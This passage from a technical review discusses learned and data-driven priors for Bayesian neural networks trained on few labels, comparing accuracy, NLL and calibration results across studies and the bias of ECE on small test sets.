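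Schnaus and colleagues also tested an isotropic prior centred on the pre-trained weights. In the NotMNIST experiment, this prior also needed about ten times as many images as the learned prior, so the learned covariance must have helped. In another experiment, a network learned to recognise household objects in six stages. Average accuracy was 95.2% with an isotropic prior centred on zero, 96.0% with one centred on the pre-trained weights and 97.3% with the learned covariance. But nearly all of the improvement from 96.0% to 97.3% came from the apples, where accuracy rose from 87.8% to 95.1% and the standard deviation was about five points or more for each method.

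Fitting a prior to source data doesn't guarantee that it will outperform a generic one. Atanov and colleagues fitted an ordinary multivariate Gaussian to the same filters that they used to train their autoencoder. On small MNIST subsets, it did slightly worse than even the standard normal prior, which used no source data. They suspect that the optimisation got stuck or that one Gaussian couldn't describe several distinct types of filter.

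*Bayesian Generative Models for Knowledge Transfer in MRI Semantic Segmentation Problems* (Kuzina, Egorov and Burnaev, 2019) compared a filter prior of this kind with ordinary pre-training. The task was to outline brain tumours using 10 or 20 labelled scans, with source information from scans of patients with a different disease. The filter prior produced outlines that overlapped more with the true ones than either pre-trained or random starting weights did. Since the pre-trained network also had access to source scans, extra data alone can't explain why the filter prior did better than pre-training.

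None of these comparisons measures how much the source information itself helps. One could measure this by learning the prior from 1%, 10% and 100% of the source images while keeping the architecture, the form of the prior and the tuning budget fixed. Repeating the test with an unrelated source would show whether the prior contains information relevant to the target or merely sets a better general scale for the weights.

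## Reading accuracy and calibration as labels become scarce

Someone with 50 labelled images often has thousands of unlabelled ones of the same kind. Sharma, Rainforth and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Unlabelled Data into Bayesian Neural Networks*, learned a prior from unlabelled images and tested the network's predictions after training it on 50 to 50,000 labels. The learned prior helped greatly when labels were scarce, but the size of the gain depends on which score is used. Some of the best calibration results came from networks that had learned almost nothing.

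### Learning a prior from unlabelled images

A conventional Bayesian neural network can't learn from an unlabelled image, because its likelihood is a probability of labels. Sharma and colleagues get round this by making up labels, using a technique called contrastive learning. Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a batch of unlabelled images (1,000 in the main experiments).
2. Make two altered copies of each image by randomly cropping it, flipping it and changing its colours.
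3. Number the original images and train the network to predict which one each copy came from.

All the layers except the last form an encoder, which turns each copy into a list of numbers called its representation. Let z be the representation of one copy, and let ωᵢ be the average representation of the two copies of image i. Apart from some random noise in the last layer, the network gives image i a probability proportional to exp(ωᵢ·z/τ), where τ is a learned constant. To predict well, it must give two copies of the same image similar representations and different images different ones.

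The training objective is adapted from a lower bound on the marginal likelihood of the made-up labels. The procedure therefore resembles MacKay's use of the marginal likelihood to choose a prior variance, except that it adjusts a whole encoder.

Sharma and colleagues then fix the encoder and add a new last layer for the real classes, with an isotropic Gaussian prior on its weights. If those weights have variance σ², a class's outputs for two images with representations z and z′ have prior covariance σ² z·z′, ignoring biases. Images with similar representations therefore tend to get the same label within a draw from the prior, but that label varies between draws. The unlabelled images influence which images are grouped together, and the model learns each group's label from the labelled images.

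This works only if the original's label is still correct for the altered copies. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after its colours are changed, but changing the colours in a photograph of a skin lesion could remove the evidence that distinguishes one kind of lesion from another.

### Scoring the prior before training

Sharma and colleagues also measured whether the prior treats the right images as similar. They paired a CIFAR-10 image with an altered copy of itself, with another image of the same class, and with an image of a different class. For each pair, they estimated the probability that a network drawn from the prior gives both images the same label. The score is the share of cases in which this probability is highest for the altered copy and lowest for the image of a different class.

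| Prior on a ResNet-20 | Score |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.26 |
| Laplace | 0.27 |
| Learned from unlabelled images | 0.68 |

A random order would be right one time in six, or 0.17, so the two simple priors do only a little better than chance. Changing the Gaussian to a Laplace distribution makes almost no difference.

Part of the learned prior's advantage follows directly from its training, which rewards the network for matching altered copies. The ranking of same-class pairs above different-class pairs is more informative, because the network never saw a real label. A score of 0.68 means that the same-class pair ranked higher in at least 68% of cases. Sharma and colleagues designed the score to detect what their training should produce, and they treat the result only as confirmation that the method works as intended.

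### Results from 50 to 50,000 labels

The main comparison uses a ResNet-18, which has roughly 40 times as many weights as the ResNet-20. The table gives the test NLL for the MAP estimate, last-layer Laplace built on that MAP network, and the network with the learned prior.

| Dataset | Labels | MAP | Last-layer Laplace | Learned prior | Gain over Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 7.594 | 2.259 | 1.047 | 1.21 |
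| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 2.504 | 1.895 | 0.454 | 1.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 1.570 | 1.327 | 0.361 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.613 | 0.424 | 0.325 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 11.86 | 4.585 | 4.505 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 5.536 | 4.359 | 2.640 | 1.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 4.319 | 3.362 | 1.689 | 1.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 1.834 | 1.469 | 1.435 | 0.03 |

The gain nearly disappears with 50,000 labels, as one would expect if the prior's influence fades with more data. But it is largest at 500 labels on both datasets, so it doesn't grow steadily as labels become scarcer. On CIFAR-100, it is almost as small with 50 labels as with 50,000.

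With no labels, neither prior favours any class, so both average predictions are uniform and both NLLs equal the logarithm of the number of classes. The gap between the priors therefore starts at zero, grows once there are enough labels to match the groups to classes, and shrinks again as the data outweigh the prior. Fifty labels cover at most half of CIFAR-100's classes, so both methods have NLLs close to 4.605, the value for uniform guessing. On CIFAR-10, fifty labels average five per class, and the learned prior already has a large advantage.

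Accuracy and ECE give a different picture of the same runs. Each cell shows accuracy first and ECE second.

| Dataset | Labels | MAP | Last-layer Laplace | Learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 14.6% / 65.9% | 14.9% / 2.7% | 66.3% / 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 31.2% / 30.0% | 32.4% / 3.2% | 84.8% / 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 56.5% / 21.0% | 53.4% / 4.5% | 87.7% / 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 83.4% / 8.4% | 85.7% / 1.5% | 88.6% / 0.8% |
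| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 3.6% / 61.6% | 3.6% / not given | 14.5% / 11.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 7.0% / 25.3% | 6.1% / 1.8% | 38.5% / 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 22.7% / 32.3% | 21.2% / 1.4% | 54.5% / 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 60.5% / 17.8% | 59.6% / 1.6% | 59.9% / 1.7% |

With 50 labels on CIFAR-100, the learned prior is four times as accurate as last-layer Laplace, although their NLLs are nearly equal. The learned prior's network is probably very underconfident. If it is underconfident throughout, its accuracy of 14.5% and ECE of 11.6% imply an average confidence of about 3%. An ensemble of these networks had higher accuracy (16.2%) and a higher ECE (13.4%), which again implies a confidence of about 3%. The prior had found useful groups of images, but the predictions gave them too little probability, so NLL alone shows almost none of the benefit.

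With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the learned prior reached 88.6% accuracy, below SWAG at 90.5% and an ensemble of five ordinary networks at 91.8%. The fixed encoder probably explains the gap. Fixing the encoder amounts to a prior that assigns probability one to a single setting of its weights, which no amount of data can change. When Sharma and colleagues also used the labelled images to train the encoder, accuracy rose to 91.7%.

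### What else differs between the methods

The learned-prior network and the MAP network differ in inference as well as in prior, because only the learned-prior network averages over its last layer. Last-layer Laplace is a closer match because it applies the same approximation to the same layer. But its encoder learned only from the labelled images, while the learned-prior network's encoder also learned from all 50,000 training images without their labels. The gain of 1.21 at 50 labels therefore measures the combined value of the extra images and the method for using them.

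In a smaller experiment, Sharma and colleagues compared their training objective with SimCLR, a standard form of contrastive learning, using either a MAP estimate or a Laplace approximation for the last layer. With pre-training on unlabelled images alone, accuracy was almost the same in every case, but the Laplace approximation considerably improved calibration. This suggests that most of the accuracy came from the unlabelled images and much of the calibration came from averaging over the last layer.

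The label counts also leave out 1,000 labelled validation images. Sharma and colleagues used these to tune the Laplace prior's variance and decide when to stop training the MAP network, even in the runs with 50 training labels. Someone with only 50 labels in total couldn't tune either method this well.

Another of their experiments, which came closer to that situation, started with 50 training labels and 50 validation labels. Each method then repeatedly chose ten more images to label, up to 500. The learned-prior network and the ensemble chose the images on which their sampled networks disagreed most. The learned-prior network was much more accurate than the ensemble and slightly more accurate than SimCLR.

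### Good calibration without useful predictions

With 50 labels on CIFAR-10, last-layer Laplace has an ECE of 2.7% and an accuracy of 14.9%, so its average confidence is between 12.2% and 17.6%. Its NLL of 2.259 is barely below the 2.303 of uniform guessing. The network has stayed close to its prior predictive, and its low confidence is appropriate because its predictions are poor.

The MAP network is about equally accurate, but its ECE of 65.9% implies an average confidence of about 80%. Its NLL of 7.594 corresponds to a typical probability of one in 2,000 for the correct label. Switching from MAP to last-layer Laplace removes unjustified confidence, which improves NLL by 5.3 but barely changes accuracy. Switching from last-layer Laplace to the learned prior adds information about the images, which improves NLL by only 1.2 but makes the network more than four times as accurate. The second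 switch is therefore much more useful to someone who needs correct labels.

ECE can even rank a much less accurate method above a more accurate one. Sharma and colleagues tested the same networks on severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images. With 50 labels, last-layer Laplace had an ECE of 4.0% and an accuracy of 13.8%, while the learned prior had an ECE of 8.4% and an accuracy of 45.5%. With 50,000 labels, the accuracy of last-layer Laplace on these images rose to 62.1%, but its ECE also rose, to 11.1%.

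Low confidence on every image also doesn't help a user recognise unfamiliar ones. Sharma and colleagues measured how often a house number from SVHN received a more uncertain prediction than a CIFAR-10 photograph. With 50 labels, this happened 48% of the time with last-layer Laplace, no better than chance, and 87% of the time with the learned prior.

### How a prior sets confidence

The usual way to make a prior more confident is to increase the variance of the weights, but this doesn't necessarily make the trained network more confident. Marek and colleagues trained ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 using Gaussian priors with many different variances. Networks drawn from the prior became more confident as the variance increased, but after training at T = 1, confidence was low at every variance. A cold posterior could reach 99% confidence even when networks drawn from its prior had almost none.

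This seems to conflict with Izmailov and colleagues' suggestion that a wide prior keeps the sampled networks confident after training. A likely reason is that Marek and colleagues used data augmentation, which softens the likelihood, and Izmailov and colleagues didn't.

Marek and colleagues therefore tried a prior that acts directly on the predicted probabilities. It starts from the Dirichlet distribution, whose density is large when some probabilities are close to zero if its parameter α is below 1. Applied to a network's weights, this density has no upper limit, because the weights can push a probability as close to zero as they like. The total is infinite, so the prior isn't a valid distribution. Their DirClip prior fixes this by putting a floor, v, under each log-probability:

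log p(ŷ) = (α − 1) Σₖ max(ln ŷₖ, v) + constant

Here ŷₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and v is a negative number such as −10 or −50. At α = 1, the prior has no effect. Smaller values of α favour more extreme predictions. The full prior multiplies this density over all the training images and combines it with an ordinary Gaussian prior on the weights.

Unlike a prior on the weights alone, DirClip adds a term to the log-posterior for each training image, so its influence doesn't fade in the usual way as the dataset grows.

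On CIFAR-10, lowering α raised training accuracy from 88% to 99% and test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, close to the result of a cold posterior. But when the sampler started from random weights, accuracy fell to chance level (10%) for α below about 0.8.

The failure arises because the sampler's steps combine two pushes. The likelihood pushes towards the correct class, while the DirClip prior pushes towards whichever class already has the highest probability. Suppose a ten-class network starts by giving a wrong class a probability of 0.6 and the other nine classes 0.044 each. A small step uphill on the combined density raises the probability of the correct class when α = 0.9 but lowers it when α = 0.5. Marek and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from a network that already labelled every training image correctly.

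Better accuracy also came with worse NLL when v was −50. Individual sampled networks gave the correct label a log-probability below −10 on almost 10% of test images, which the cold posterior's networks never did. Averaging helps if at least one sampled network gives the correct label a reasonable probability, but most of the experiments used only eight networks. DirClip needed about 200 networks to reach the NLL that a cold posterior reached with about 20. Marek and colleagues conclude that cold posteriors remain the practical choice.

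The experiments with DirClip didn't include small training sets, where its effect could be quite different. DirClip encourages extreme predictions on the training images, and a flexible network can fit all the labels in a set of 50 images and still be wrong about most new ones. Its predictions would then be well calibrated only if the sampled networks disagreed about the new images.

A prior can also encourage caution where it is appropriate. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) starts with a Gaussian centred on pre-trained weights and adds a term that favours uncertain predictions on a chosen set of inputs unlike the training data. This requires suitable examples of such inputs, but it targets uncertainty at unfamiliar cases instead of raising it for every case.

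### Calibration of infinitely wide networks

The poor calibration of ordinary networks could come from the prior or from using a single trained network. In *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested this with infinitely wide networks, for which the prior on functions is exactly a Gaussian process. This let them sample from the posterior without searching the space of weights. They compared the Gaussian process with an ordinary finite network that used the same prior settings, training both on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images.

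| Network | Accuracy | ECE | NLL per test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, finite | 48.7% | 20.9% | 1.74 |
| Fully connected, infinite | 51.8% | 7.2% | 1.40 |
| Convolutional, finite | 57.6% | 28.3% | 2.18 |
| Convolutional, infinite | 60.9% | 3.1% | 1.12 |

When Adlam and colleagues retuned all the settings of the finite convolutional network, its accuracy rose to 63.2%, above that of the infinite one, but its ECE was still 26.5%. They conclude that ordinary training is partly responsible for the poor calibration. The same prior can therefore give well or badly calibrated predictions, depending on the inference method. But infinite networks also differ from finite ones in that their hidden layers don't learn new features from the data.

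They also trained an infinitely wide network on small subsets of CIFAR-10, using features from a network pre-trained on ImageNet as its inputs. The infinitely wide network predicted numerical targets for the classes, and they converted its outputs into probabilities. The results are medians over many kinds and strengths of image corruption.

| Training images | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
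| 100 | 67.4% | 4.0% | 0.991 |
| 1,000 | 75.8% | 6.2% | 0.746 |
| 5,000 | 78.4% | 2.3% | 0.682 |
| 10,000 | 79.8% | 2.7% | 0.655 |

Accuracy and NLL improve with each increase in the number of training images, but ECE is worse with 1,000 images than with 100. An ordinary finite network trained on the same features with the full training set reached 80.2% accuracy but had an ECE of 16.0% and an NLL of 1.517. The infinite network had better ECE and NLL with only 100 images, although its accuracy was much lower.

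A second set of results is even better, with 82.1% accuracy and an ECE of 1.7% from 1,000 images, but it used features from a network trained on CIFAR-10's own labels. It therefore doesn't show what one could achieve with only 1,000 labels.

### Measuring calibration with few test images

All these comparisons used thousands of test images. A small project may have only a few dozen, which biases ECE upwards. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, its accuracy in each group will differ from its confidence by chance, and ECE counts every difference as calibration error.

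For a group of m images with confidence p, chance alone makes accuracy differ from confidence by about √(2p(1 − p)/(πm)) on average. The table shows the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model when the images are divided equally among ten groups and confidences are close to 0.7.

| Test images | Images per group | Expected ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 17% |
| 200 | 20 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3.7% |
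| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.2% |

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same problem in simulations of realistic image classifiers. With fewer than 500 test images, they could reliably detect only calibration errors above 10%, and detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 images. By that standard, the difference between ECEs of 2.7% and 1.7% in Sharma and colleagues' results, measured on 9,000 images, is too small to rank the two methods.

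Roelofs and colleagues recommend computing ECE with groups that contain equal numbers of images instead of covering equal ranges of confidence. Ordinary networks give most images a confidence near 1, so equal ranges leave some groups almost empty. A Bayesian network trained on few labels may have the opposite problem, with most confidences near 1 divided by the number of classes. Roelofs and colleagues also propose increasing the number of groups only as long as accuracy keeps rising from one group to the next. Choosing a recalibration method by this version of ECE gave the best method for seven of ten trained networks, compared with three for the standard version.

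Using fewer groups reduces the differences due to chance but lets overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a group. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived bounds on the bias that give an optimal number of groups for a given sample size. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023) avoids fixed groups by smoothing over images with similar predictions. On CIFAR-10, its estimate from a few hundred test images was close to its estimate from all 10,000.

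NLL needs no groups and doesn't have this upward bias, but one very bad prediction can dominate it. If a model assigns a log-probability of −50 to the correct label for one image in a test set of 200, that image alone adds 0.25 to the average. Reporting the largest individual losses alongside the mean would show whether this has happened.

### Validation labels and random variation

Choosing a prior's variance normally requires a validation set, which uses labels that could have gone into training. Holding out a fifth of 50 labelled images leaves 40 for training and ten for validation. If the true accuracy is 70%, an estimate from ten images has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish between most reasonable choices of variance.

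Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025), in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, tune the prior without a validation set by maximising a lower bound on the evidence, computed on the training images. This bound rewards fitting the labels and penalises moving the approximate posterior away from the prior. They found that when the network had many weights and the approximate posterior was a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, the penalty outweighed the fit to the labels and the network badly underfitted.

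Their remedy gives the likelihood more weight and leaves the prior unchanged, which is equivalent to a likelihood temperature below 1. On image and text classifiers, it cut search time from more than 88 hours to under three, with similar accuracy. It saves labels and time, but the results no longer test the prior under ordinary Bayes' rule.

The choice of labelled images and randomness in training add further variation. In *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2023) reviewed 415 papers and describe large differences between training runs that differ only in such random choices. In Sharma and colleagues' results with 500 CIFAR-10 labels, SWAG's average accuracy was 31.5% with a standard error of 7.4 points, so its apparent 7.7-point deficit against the ensemble could easily be due to chance. The learned prior's average was 84.8%, with a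 standard error of only 0.2 points. A prior that keeps results stable across subsets has a practical advantage that average accuracy doesn't measure.

### Small medical-image sets

Medical imaging is the most common motivation for seeking good uncertainty estimates from few labels, but recent studies rarely test the prior by itself. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, state that Bayesian networks often become less accurate and give worse uncertainty estimates when samples are small or classes are very imbalanced. They used mean-field variational inference on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions and retinas, with the retinal task as their test of scarce data.

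One study reports better calibration on all three tasks and robust performance when data were scarce. Its method adds a training penalty for confident mistakes and uncertain correct answers, then rescales the predictions with two temperatures. Because the method changes both the training objective and the final probabilities, the improvement doesn't show whether the prior was good or bad.

Xu and colleagues also discuss an earlier measure that counts a prediction as satisfactory if it is either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. This matches how a clinic might use a classifier, sending uncertain cases to a doctor. But a network that is uncertain about every image and right about 15% of them would score 85%. Anyone using this measure should also report how many cases the network can handle without referral.

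Differences in test set size can also distort comparisons between medical datasets. *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models* compared five ordinary networks on three sets of breast images. All five had their highest ECE on BUSI, the smallest and most varied set. According to the study, those estimates were more variable because there were few images per confidence group. The networks may have been worse calibrated on BUSI, but the upward bias of ECE would raise the scores even if they weren't.

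*Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (Dayton and Schizas, 2025) reports an advantage on standard image benchmarks when training data are limited or corrupted. Dayton and Schizas added a consistency condition that effectively modifies the prior, but they also changed the architecture to use information about the shape of the data. A medical study could isolate the prior's effect by keeping the architecture, inference and recalibration fixed and scoring each prior on the same patients at several label counts.
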